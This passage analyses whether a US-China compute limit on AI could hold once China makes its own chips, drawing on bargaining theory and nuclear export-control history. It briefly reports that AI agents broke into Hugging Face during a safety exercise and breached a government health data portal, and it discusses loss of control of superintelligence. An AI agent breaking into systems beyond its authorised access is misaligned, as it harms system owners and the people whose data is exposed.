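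There is no compute limit, so nobody has observed whether dependence on foreign chips makes China comply with one. The nearest evidence comes from trade disputes. In April 2025 Washington stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had slowed down to satisfy earlier controls, and in July it reversed the decision. *Back to the Future*, an analysis by the China research firm Rhodium Group, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the reversal to China's supply of rare earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be no such trade. If Lutnick was right, access to chips did help to win a concession from Beijing. But China had first used its magnet supply as leverage to get the chips, and a few export licences are a far smaller concession than a ceiling on national AI development.

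A student prize essay, China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), takes three conditions for successful economic pressure from the political scientist William Norris. The target must need the trade more than the sender does, it must lack substitutes, and the demand must be small enough for the target to grant. Chinese developers still want Nvidia's chips for training, so the supplier has some influence. A strict compute limit would make the last condition hard to meet, unless China also saw the limit as serving its own security.

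### How dependence ends

The economist Raymond Vernon described a similar decline in bargaining power, which he called the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). A foreign mining company can demand good terms before it invests, because the host country needs its money and skill. Once the mine is dug, the company cannot take it away, and local staff learn to run it. The government then raises taxes or rewrites the contract.

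Manufacturing turned out differently, according to Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), which covers 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries. Where technology kept changing, the companies lost bargaining power very slowly and sometimes gained it, because the host government always needed the next product. AI chips look more like these products than like the output of a mine, and some forecasts show Nvidia's lead over Huawei widening. However, few of those host governments had China's money or its determination to replace the foreign supplier. A growing lead also helps the supplier little if the rival can break the compute limit with inferior chips.

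Leverage could also fade without any new chip factories in China. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) disputes that chips are a permanent chokepoint. It argues that better algorithms let developers do more with the hardware they have, and cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (early 2025) draws a different lesson from DeepSeek, which acknowledged that a shortage of chips held it back. Developers with more chips can adopt the same methods to build larger models, so extra chips remain useful even as algorithms improve.

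A country that uses its leverage may lose it sooner. Rhodium Group writes that the American controls of October 2022 "turbocharged" China's drive for self-reliance. Chip bans also give Huawei more customers, which is one reason the Trump administration gave for allowing H20 sales. According to Rhodium Group, European and Japanese toolmakers say that if they stopped servicing their machines in China, Chinese engineers who had trained on them would quickly take over the work. The toolmakers have revenue at stake, but American policymakers had by then come to accept faster Chinese self-reliance as a drawback of the controls.

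However, China wanted its own chip industry long before the 2022 controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made domestic production a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. Controls also deny China the tools it needs to catch up, above all extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Rhodium Group cites a Financial Times report that SMIC raised the yield on its Ascend line from 20% to 40% in about a year. Other estimates are lower, and foreign engineers were still servicing SMIC's machines at the time, so the improvement is weak evidence that isolation speeds progress.

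Selling chips would not remove the incentive to replace them either. Under a policy of always selling China something slightly better than Huawei can make, each Huawei advance would let China buy better American chips. Rhodium Group therefore expects Beijing to keep supporting domestic chipmakers under that policy too. Nobody can observe how fast China would have moved without controls, but most plausibly they make China more determined to produce its own chips and less able to do so. Chip bans are the most likely to hasten self-sufficiency, because they create customers for Chinese chips without taking any tools from Chinese factories. Equipment bans also create demand for local substitutes, but China has found those much harder to make.

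The two-period example assumes that the supplier can secure 0.7 in both periods by acting now. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the standard theory does not specify how fighting solves the commitment problem. The same objection applies to a chip cutoff, because China can keep building factories afterward. If the supplier's share fell to 0.3 in the second period anyway, breaking off would bring 0.7 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.9, less than the 1.2 from waiting. The supplier should break off only if it expects to keep more than 0.6 in the second period. It might keep that much if a few years' lead in AI brought a lasting advantage. Otherwise, it would do better to take what the rival offers now, even though the limit might not last.

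### What each side knows

The theory applies even if the parties do not know when dependence will end. Suppose they agree on the probability that the supplier's later share will fall to 0.3 rather than stay at 0.7. Waiting is then better than breaking off as long as that probability is below 75%. Shared doubt about China's progress can therefore make a deal easier.

Disagreement about this probability makes a bargain harder to reach. A rival that puts it at 50% would offer the supplier 0.9 in the first period, expecting that to be enough. A supplier that puts it at 70% would need 0.98 and would turn the offer down, although the rival could have offered more. Such disagreements are likely. Rhodium Group reports that American officials put Huawei's 2025 output of Ascend chips at 200,000, while other estimates reached 700,000 or more once they included processors Huawei had obtained from TSMC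 through front companies.

The rival, China, also has reasons to mislead the supplier about how dependent it is. While the two sides are negotiating what China will get in return for restraint, it gains from seeming dependent, because a supplier that expects to keep its leverage will settle for less now. If the supplier is considering a cutoff, though, China is better off appearing self-sufficient. The supplier therefore has reason to discount what China says about its chipmaking, whether it claims strength or weakness.

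Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment, which an adversary may not be able to see. In their model, peace prevails when the investment is perfectly transparent, because the threat of preventive war deters states from making it. When states can hide the investment, they may try to complete it before an adversary can respond, and an adversary may attack without conclusive evidence that they are investing.

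China's chip programme is also a deliberate investment. Outsiders can see new factories much more easily than yields, stockpiles and secret orders. Transparency would probably deter this investment less than it does in the model, because Washington has already imposed many of the controls it might have held in reserve and does not threaten war over chip factories. Better information would still help both sides judge how long the supplier's leverage will last, and would make the supplier less likely to act on an exaggerated fear.

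### Enforcement after dependence

No court or police force could compel China or the United States to keep a compute limit, and each can veto action against itself in the UN Security Council. That supports the premise that nobody could hold the rival to its word, though supplier states could still penalize a violation. China would still trade with them in many other goods, and it might still need foreign parts and servicing for its chip factories.

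A threat to punish violations later also has a credibility problem. Fearon notes that the declining side would not lose bargaining power if it could commit itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. Similarly, a supplier state could preserve some of its influence by binding itself to punish a future violation. But when the violation occurred, broad sanctions might hurt the supplier's own companies more than the violation did. The rival would expect the supplier to back down, so penalties that do the supplier little harm are more credible.

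Fearon also mentions that the rising state could avoid this problem by limiting the sources of its new strength. European powers that gained territory in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries sometimes let others make compensating gains, which reduced the incentive for a preventive war. The equivalent for China would be to stop or slow the expansion of its own chip factories in return for a secure foreign supply, but it would then have to trust the supplier.

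### The supplier's own promise

The supplier state cannot easily promise to keep supplying chips. Suppose the rival in the two-period example agrees to stop building factories. It is then still the weaker side in the second period, and if the supplier threatens a cutoff, the rival's fallback is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. If the rival had kept building, it could have held out for 0.8. A promise of future chips does not make up for that loss, because the supplier can withdraw it once the rival has no alternative. The supplier might also want to renegotiate for reasons unrelated to the rival's conduct, such as a change of government or a dispute about Taiwan.

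The American record gives China reason to worry. After the United States reversed its ban on H20 chip sales to China in July 2025, officials claimed for the first time that they had always intended the ban as a bargaining chip, according to Rhodium Group. Rhodium distinguishes such temporary controls from "foundational" ones, mainly on chipmaking equipment, which aim to hold back Chinese production permanently. Buyers could not tell in advance which kind the H20 ban was. Rhodium expected Chinese companies to buy the chips but keep investing in Huawei's alternatives, in case the United States reversed its policy again.

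Chatham House called American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" in April 2026. The Trump administration had scrapped its predecessor's worldwide rule on chip exports and allowed sales of the more powerful H200 with a 25% tariff, while members of Congress pushed for tighter controls. The remote-access rule that Beijing objected to followed in November. Even if Washington had good reasons for each decision, a Chinese planner has to consider whether an American promise to supply chips would survive the next policy decision.

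A formal agreement would help only in part. Powell writes that commitment problems can arise because no authority stands above states and because one Congress cannot bind another. Presidents can also reverse their predecessors' decisions. In 2018 the United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping its commitments. Iran had accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for economic relief that Washington could end simply by deciding to.

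Washington also faces pressure to keep its promises. Nvidia earns money from every sale to China and has lobbied successfully for permission to sell. China can also punish a broken promise by withholding rare earths, as it did in 2025, when its restrictions threatened production lines around the world. This threat makes an American promise more believable. But the United States and its allies are developing other sources of rare earths, so China's leverage may fade too. Beijing would then have the same reason as Washington to doubt a long agreement.

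The supplier might want to keep some chip controls even under an agreement. *Hedging for Better Bets*, an article in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, models a declining state that does not know whether a rising one has hostile aims. Limited containment reduces what a hostile state gains by pretending to cooperate, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. If China kept to a compute limit while some controls remained, Washington could be more confident that China had reasons to comply beyond receiving the next chip delivery. But Beijing might take the remaining controls as proof that Washington would never give it a secure supply of chips.

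The supplier could reduce the rival's exposure to a broken promise by delivering several years' worth of chips at the start, or by letting the rival stockpile spare parts and memory. But the rival could then also survive a cutoff imposed for its own violation. Small, regular deliveries keep the threat of a cutoff effective for longer, but they leave the rival dependent on the supplier's goodwill, which gives it a reason to keep building its own factories.

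## When a state keeps a limit without a supplier's threat

Once a rival no longer fears a chip cutoff, it will keep a compute limit only if it expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. An agreement is self-enforcing, meaning it needs no outside enforcer, when this is true of every party. The economist Scott Barrett explained the success of some environmental treaties this way, and Gan (2026) asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* what would make a pause in AI development self-enforcing.

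### The compliance condition

Suppose a state gets C each period it keeps the limit. If it breaks the limit, it gets a larger amount, T, each period until the other side responds, and P each period after that. The detection lag, k, is the number of periods between the start of the violation and the response. The discount factor is d, which was written as δ in Powell's condition.

Keeping the limit indefinitely is worth:

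C + dC + d²C + … = C / (1 − d)

Breaking it brings T for k periods and P from then on, which is worth:

[(1 − d^k)T + d^k P] / (1 − d)

The state complies if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to:

d^k ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

The numerator is what the state gains in each period before the response, and the denominator is how much its payoff drops when the response comes.

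Suppose the rival gets C = 3 per period if it complies with the limit and T = 5 per period if it breaks the limit, until the response comes after k = 1 period. From then on it gets P per period. While the rival depends on foreign chips, a cutoff leaves it with nothing, so P = 0 and it complies if its discount factor d, the weight it gives the next period's payoff relative to this one's, is at least 0.40. Once it makes its own chips, it still gets P = 2 after the response, and d must be at least 0.67. If the response then takes four periods instead of one, d must be at least 0.90. If P is higher than C, the state would rather be punished than comply, and no discount factor is high enough.

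| Payoff after the response (P) | Minimum d, lag of 1 period | Minimum d, lag of 4 periods |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (dependent) | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 2 (self-sufficient) | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 3 or more | None | None |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that self-sufficiency need not end a limit. If P = 2, a government that discounts the future by 5% a year (a d of about 0.95) would comply even if the other side took four years to respond. Doubts about the agreement itself make d smaller. A 20% chance each year that the deal collapses for an unrelated reason, such as a crisis over Taiwan, lowers d to 0.76. The same government would then comply if the response took one year but not if it took two.

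Powell's condition describes when shifting power prevents two sides from reaching an agreement, while the compliance condition describes when a state will keep an agreement it has already signed.

### Violations before independence

A rival with d = 0.6 would comply if it were permanently dependent but not if it were self-sufficient. It would break the limit before it became self-sufficient, because the punishment comes one period after the violation.

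If the rival breaks the limit in its last period of dependence on foreign chips, it gets 5 at once and 2 in every later period, because it is already self-sufficient when the response comes. That is worth 5 + 0.6 × 2 / 0.4 = 8.0. If it waits one period, it gets 3 now and can then break the limit on the same terms, which is worth 3 + 0.6 × 8.0 = 7.8. The rival therefore breaks the limit while it still depends on foreign chips.

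One period earlier, the rival would get 5 from a violation, nothing in the next period because of the cutoff, and 2 in each period after that. That is worth 6.8, less than the 7.8 from waiting, so the rival still complies.

Supplier states would need time to discover a violation and agree on a response, and a penalty such as a servicing cutoff would then take more time to hurt the rival. The longer this lag, the earlier the rival breaks the limit. With d = 0.85 and a lag of four periods, it does so four periods before independence. A supplier state therefore has to consider whether a cutoff will still hurt the rival when it takes effect.

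If the supplier state expects the rival to break the limit on a known date, it has less reason to restrain its own AI development until then, and the rival may expect it to abandon the limit early. Uncertainty about the date makes early abandonment less likely, because neither side knows which period is the last in which cutting off chip supplies would work.

### Four ways to restore compliance

An agreement could change four quantities in the condition. The next table shows how much each would have to change for a self-sufficient rival with d = 0.6 if the others stayed the same.

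| Change | Starting value | Value needed, lag of 1 period | Value needed, lag of 4 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise C, the payoff from complying | 3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Lower T, the payoff before the response | 5 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| Lower P, the payoff after the response | 2 | 1.7 | −10.4 |
| Shorten k, the lag | 1 or 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When the response is fast, a small change in any of the four is enough. When it takes four periods, harsher penalties are nearly useless, because an impatient state cares little about a punishment that far off. Supplier states that lose their chip leverage would then gain more from faster detection than from new sanctions.

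Shared benefits from AI could raise C. Trade sanctions could lower P, as could any remaining dependence of Chinese chip factories on foreign parts or services. The design of the agreement affects T. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) looks for the type of agreement that least increases the first defector's chance of winning the race. It concludes that agreements based on verification would probably be more stable than they first appear, because a state that left one suddenly would struggle to build a large lead.

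Gan models the effect of response time in more detail. A leading country and a follower six months behind it both pause work on more capable AI. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader can respond only by restarting its own programme before the follower catches up. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it breaks the pause and the other doesn't respond, and 1.0 if they race. The follower then complies if the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

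This is the fraction from the compliance condition, with the chance of detection in place of d^k. In the earlier example, the chance of detection would have to be 40% while the rival was dependent and 67% once it was self-sufficient. A chance high enough to deter a rational violator still protects the other side poorly if the violator miscalculates. At Gan's threshold, an attempted breakout succeeds 68% of the time.

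Monitoring also becomes more expensive as the pause goes on, because both countries keep adding compute and a follower that resumes later catches up faster. Catching up takes 12 months if the follower resumes at the start of the pause and 5.7 months if it resumes two years in. After 18.9 months, adequate monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the start. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts.

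Chip self-sufficiency could shorten the time available to respond. In Gan's model, the follower initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as it catches up. A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, could close the gap in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. More domestic chips would weaken the threat of a cutoff and leave less time to detect a violation. Freezing the stock of accelerators would help, since the time to respond shrinks in the model only because compute keeps growing.

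### Whether the rival wants to exceed the limit

All these calculations assume that T is higher than C, so the rival would exceed the limit if nobody responded. This assumption may be wrong, because an AI system that escaped human control could harm the country that built it as much as any other.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, and defects only if it fears that the other will. If a compute limit is a stag hunt, T is lower than C, so a state doesn't want to break the limit while others keep it. Each side then needs a way to punish violations less than it needs assurance that the other is complying, so losing the threat of a chip cutoff would matter much less.

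Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence has this structure. They say that a system powerful enough to give its first owner a decisive military advantage, as people who favour racing assume it would, would also threaten its owner's survival if it escaped control, and that a rival might go to war to stop it from being built. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

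With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will do the same, so verification could be far from perfect. But that threshold depends on how much worse racing is than mutual restraint. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3, racing alone 2.5, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0. This is still a stag hunt, but each state would have to be 80% sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself.

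A state can also fear losing control of AI and still decide to race. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds. If it does not build one, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will, and it considers that outcome just as bad. The United States therefore builds one, even though it would prefer that neither country did.

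*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries. It finds that they are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are greater than the advantage, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence, so it does not cover an agreement that prevents anyone from building it.

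*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also finds a prisoner's dilemma. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always loses. This result follows largely from the measure's omission of the damage from losing control. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) includes accumulating risks such as misuse and loss of control in its model of the race, and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

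Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate where one kind of game turns into the other. They assume that a racing winner has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about who would win, their formulas give these results:

| Cost of catastrophe, relative to the value of a safe win | Outcome |
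|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both states race |
| From about 1.6 to 8.9 | Stag hunt: both pause or both race |
| Above about 8.9 | Each state pauses whatever the other does |

If the loser still gets 30% of what the winner gets, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8. A leader who thinks uncontrolled AI could kill everyone would presumably put the harm far above either figure, so the disagreement is mostly about whether leaders believe the danger is real and likely. A leader who puts the risk well below 15% might keep racing even if the possible catastrophe were very large.

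Fear of AI can also weaken punishment. In Gan's model, the leader's threat to restart its programme is credible only if it would rather restart than stay paused while the follower advances. Gan borrows a scenario in which an immediate race brings an 80% chance of catastrophe. In that scenario, the leader would rather stay paused, and its threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. A state that fears AI this much may be unwilling to answer a violation by racing, so it would need a penalty that does not add to the danger.

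### What the two governments say

Chinese officials often describe uncontrolled AI as a shared danger. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that you cannot accelerate with confidence unless you have control of the brakes. Xi made a similar point about human control to Trump in Shenzhen, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman said China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

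None of these statements includes an offer to cap China's compute. China also risks little by making them, because it is behind and a shared limit might slow the United States more. China would give stronger evidence of its own interest in a limit if it held back its leading developers at some disadvantage to itself.

Some prominent Chinese scientists go further than their government. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, as did the Western AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Roussel and colleagues report that critics at the American Enterprise Institute responded by pointing to the Chinese company Alibaba, which was planning to invest more than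 $53 billion toward superintelligence. Scientists in both countries may share a fear that their companies and governments do not act on.

American officials acknowledge the danger but mostly reject limits. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed American leadership in AI. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve that leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He took the same position in his APEC remarks in November.

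Treasury Secretary Bessent has given more attention to the risks. Yeni Şafak reports that he wants the talks with China to cover autonomous agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. The Straits Times reports that he also expects the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, but that he warned against "illusions" about their differences. Testing and warnings might make continued development safer, but neither requires a country to stop at a given amount of compute.

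VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States leads in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. That makes a limit harder to keep, because Roussel and colleagues find that two states are most tempted to race when they are nearly level.

AI incidents could change how both governments see the risk. In July 2026, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic first step is for the countries to discuss how each sees the risks of advanced AI. Such talks would be useful in a stag hunt, because each side needs to know whether the other is afraid too. But talks alone would give limited assurance, because states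 can exaggerate their fear to get a rival to slow down.

Both governments say they want to avoid losing control of AI, but neither has said that it would give up a lead to do so. We therefore cannot tell from their public statements whether either would keep a limit when it could gain a lead by breaking it. An agreement drafted now would have to assume that either country might break it if it could do so unnoticed.

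### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that the response ends the violator's advantage. But the violator might be so far ahead by then that it keeps T permanently. In the example with C = 3 and T = 5, a 60% chance of this is enough to make the limit unenforceable against a dependent rival, however patient the rival is. For a self-sufficient rival, a one-in-three chance is enough.

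Scholars disagree about whether AI could bring such a lead. Fearon doubts that AI could cancel out nuclear deterrence. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that even a state with a very large AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival, because the state could not test a disarming first strike in realistic conditions and the rival could use decoys or other ways to deliver its weapons. Karl Mueller replies in the same collection that leaders act on what they believe about AI. A government that wrongly expected a permanent lead might still break the limit to get it.

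A temporary lead may also be less valuable than the models imply. In one of Gan's calculations, a follower that secretly resumes at the start of a three-year pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after it restarts. The violation benefits the follower only if it can do something valuable with its lead in the meantime.

The condition treats each country as having a single set of payoffs, but the people who decide whether to comply have their own. Trump has about two years left in office, so he might care less than his successors about a punishment in the 2030s. An AI company could gain from a violation while the whole country bore the penalty. Local officials could hide a violation to protect an important employer, so a country might break the limit without its national government having decided to. Some local officials in China hid industrial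 pollution for this reason until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

**More than two parties.** Other states could develop advanced AI while the United States and China held back, which would make compliance less valuable to both. Roussel and colleagues expect more competitors to make a pause harder to sustain. A self-sufficient China could also export accelerators, which might free third countries from the threat of an American cutoff. And if several states had to punish a violation together, each would have a reason to leave the punishment to the others.

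## Nuclear supply controls after states built their own capability

No state has yet freed itself from the threat of a chip cutoff while a compute limit was in force, but many have stopped depending on foreign nuclear suppliers. In the 1950s only a few governments could make the material for a bomb, and they could ask for promises of peaceful use in return for reactors and fuel. Twenty countries have since built gas centrifuges, the cheapest machines for enriching uranium. The main nuclear treaty recognises five of them as having weapons, and ten of the other fifteen never built a bomb. States can therefore refrain from building weapons even after suppliers lose their leverage, though the reasons differ from country to country.

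### The original bargain

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share to the 3% to 5% that most power reactors need, or to the roughly 90% that weapons designers prefer. Plutonium, the other bomb material, forms in reactor fuel, and reprocessing plants separate it from the used fuel. A state with neither kind of plant usually depends on a foreign supplier for its fuel and cannot easily make a bomb.

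Early suppliers attached conditions to individual sales. The buyer promised peaceful use and accepted safeguards on what it had bought, meaning inspections and accounts of nuclear material. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons agreed never to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguard all their nuclear material, not just what they had bought. In return they kept access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament.

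Access to technology was only one reason states accepted nuclear controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) explains that nobody could force states to give up the right to build weapons, so the rules had to serve their core interests. Many could do without a bomb because a superpower protected them.

A state that enriches its own uranium is no longer vulnerable to a fuel cutoff, and it has a short route to a bomb because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. But if it belongs to the NPT, it must still declare its uranium and admit inspectors, because these duties cover all nuclear material in the country, wherever it came from. It can leave the treaty with three months' notice. A compute limit could likewise still apply after a country started making its own chips, if the limit covered every accelerator in the country, imported or domestic.

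### How many states did it themselves

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT who had advised the US State Department, studied the spread of centrifuges. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled materials. He gives the details in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* (2014). Of the 20 countries that acquired centrifuges, 17 started with simple machines that export controls do not effectively cover, and 14 developed them to a level suitable for weapons without foreign assistance. (A former British ambassador to the IAEA, Jenkins, counts 13 in his review of Kemp's article.)

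The centrifuge programmes were small. The British and American ones of the early 1960s had at most 15 technical staff, and each perfected a design for mass production in about 15 months. The average for programmes with known dates was 25 months. Kemp estimates that about 5,000 simple centrifuges could make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for one basic implosion bomb. At roughly $1,800 each, the inflation-adjusted price of an early German model, they would cost $9 million. Earlier enrichment methods needed huge industrial plants. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's comparison of one such effort, which used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit, with a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria.

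American officials warned in a 1960 memo, now in the Wilson Center's archive, that centrifuges could bring bomb material within reach of 20 to 30 countries. The US government agreed with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands to keep centrifuge designs secret, according to the National Security Archive, but it had already published reports by Gernot Zippe, an engineer who had worked on the Soviet design. Most of the later independent programmes started from those reports.

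Dependence on foreign suppliers also gave countries a reason to develop their own supply. Eleven countries, including Japan, Sweden and Italy, started centrifuge programmes with the stated aim of self-sufficiency. In 1973 the United States briefly stopped taking orders for enriched uranium because it feared a shortage, and Kemp writes that this made self-sufficiency seem more important. Customers drew much the same conclusion from the pause as Chinese chip buyers did from the H20 ban, although the United States had not meant to punish anyone.

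Kemp concludes that governments should worry less about access to technology and more about states' motives for wanting nuclear weapons, such as fear of a neighbour or a desire for status. When MIT News asked him in *3 Questions* why most states that could build nuclear weapons had not, he pointed to their economic and security ties with countries like the United States and to the norm against nuclear weapons. He would still keep some controls. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he thinks they restrict the spread of high-performance centrifuges and other routes to a bomb, and further hinder badly organised programmes such as Libya's and Iraq's.

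Kemp's sample includes only countries that succeeded, many of them rich industrial states, so it is weaker evidence about poorer countries. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues, against Kemp, that the countries that have caused most alarm (Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea) could not make centrifuges by themselves and relied on illicit foreign purchases. Kemp replies that stolen designs often slowed these programmes, because the drawings were incomplete and the machines were harder to build than the simple Soviet type. Nobody can know how Pakistan would have done without the stolen designs. But if these countries did depend on imports, tighter controls could have delayed them for longer.

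### What the controls achieved

Bell and colleagues (2023) credit American sanctions with deterring some states from starting nuclear programmes and imposing significant costs on those that went ahead. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller likewise finds that since the late 1970s, the threat of sanctions has deterred most states that depended heavily on the United States from starting a programme, though sanctions have rarely stopped one already under way. The states that did start had little to lose, so judging sanctions only by the cases in which they were imposed understates the policy's effect.

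Both findings are compatible with Kemp's. A state that can build centrifuges may still hold back for fear of penalties to its trade or its military alliance. The equivalent for compute would be a threat to China's wider trade, which could still work after China no longer needs foreign chips. But China is much more able to retaliate than most of the states that American sanctions deterred.

The following cases cover states that all developed their own means of making bomb material and then took different paths.

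| State | Own source of bomb material | Weapons | Restraint it later accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Reprocessing, 1960s | Tests in 1974 and 1998 | Safeguards on civilian sites and a pledge not to test, 2008 |
| Pakistan | Centrifuges, around 1980 | Tests in 1998 | No formal limit |
| Argentina | Enrichment by gaseous diffusion, announced 1983 | None | Mutual inspections, 1991; NPT, 1995 |
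| Brazil | Centrifuges, announced 1987 | None | Mutual inspections, 1991; NPT, 1998 |
| South Africa | Enrichment by its own method, late 1970s | Six bombs | Disarmament and NPT, 1991 |

### India

India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied, using heavy water from the United States. It had promised both countries peaceful use, and it called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Because India had its own reprocessing plant, its suppliers could not withhold the plutonium. They could only punish India afterwards, as Canada did by ending its nuclear cooperation.

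In 1975 seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting to agree on common export rules, so that a buyer refused by one could not turn to another. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). From 1992 its members required most buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India refused and tested weapons again in 1998.

The controls still hurt India's power industry. India mined too little uranium for its reactors, which by 2008 were running at roughly half capacity. Although India already had the bomb, it needed foreign uranium, which gave the suppliers something to offer. At a meeting that ended on 6 September 2008, the NSG adopted by consensus a statement based on an American draft, according to the *NSG Public Statement* (2008). India became eligible for nuclear trade without giving up its weapons or joining the NPT.

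In return, India would put its civilian reactors under safeguards. It also committed to follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules and continue its moratorium on testing, according to the group's waiver (2008). But India did not open its military plants to inspection or accept a cap on the number of its weapons. Kimball (2008), of the Arms Control Association, called the exemption "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". One objection was that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for bombs.

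Having lost their leverage, the suppliers offered India status and renewed trade instead. In a statement published by Outlook India, India's prime minister welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime" and the recognition of India as a state with advanced nuclear technology. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since, but this is weak evidence that the exemption worked, because India had announced its testing moratorium ten years earlier. The suppliers had mainly lowered their demands to terms India would accept, as Powell's and Fearon's theories would predict when power shifts. The United States also wanted India as a partner and had less interest in keeping it isolated.

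Each side still had some doubt about the other's promises. NSG members would consult if any of them thought circumstances required it, according to NonPro Archive's *India NSG Exemption* (2008). That leaves open whether another Indian nuclear test would end all supplies. In 2011 the group barred sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states outside the NPT. India's government objected that the exemption had involved commitments on both sides and that its partners must honour theirs, The Hindu reported.

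### Pakistan

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch centrifuge contractor in the 1970s and took designs and supplier lists back to Pakistan. Pakistan also wanted a reprocessing plant from France, but France withdrew under American pressure. Losing the plutonium route left Pakistan more reliant on centrifuges, and it bought parts for them through a network of foreign companies. According to Kemp, early detection let other governments delay the programme by obstructing its purchases, but they could not reverse it.

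The United States could also influence Pakistan through aid. It cut most of that aid in 1979, but resumed large payments because it needed Pakistan's help after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Hal Brands quotes Harold Brown, then defence secretary, on American objections to the nuclear programme: "we will now set that aside for the time being."

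Research by Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller, which the forum reviews, found that American officials still pressed Pakistan to keep its capability hidden and not to test. Pakistan did not test until May 1998, 17 days after India's first test that month. Alliance pressure had limited what Pakistan did openly, but it did not stop Pakistan from testing once India had.

A supplier can therefore have leverage and use it for something other than enforcement. A future American president might likewise overlook a Chinese violation of a compute limit if Washington needed Beijing's help in a crisis. Pakistan also became a supplier when A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

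### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had been rivals for decades, and both built enrichment plants while outside the NPT. Brazil ordered reactors and fuel technology from West Germany in 1975, over American objections, and its navy developed centrifuges in a separate, secret programme. Neither country had built a bomb when civilians replaced its military government, in 1983 in Argentina and 1985 in Brazil.

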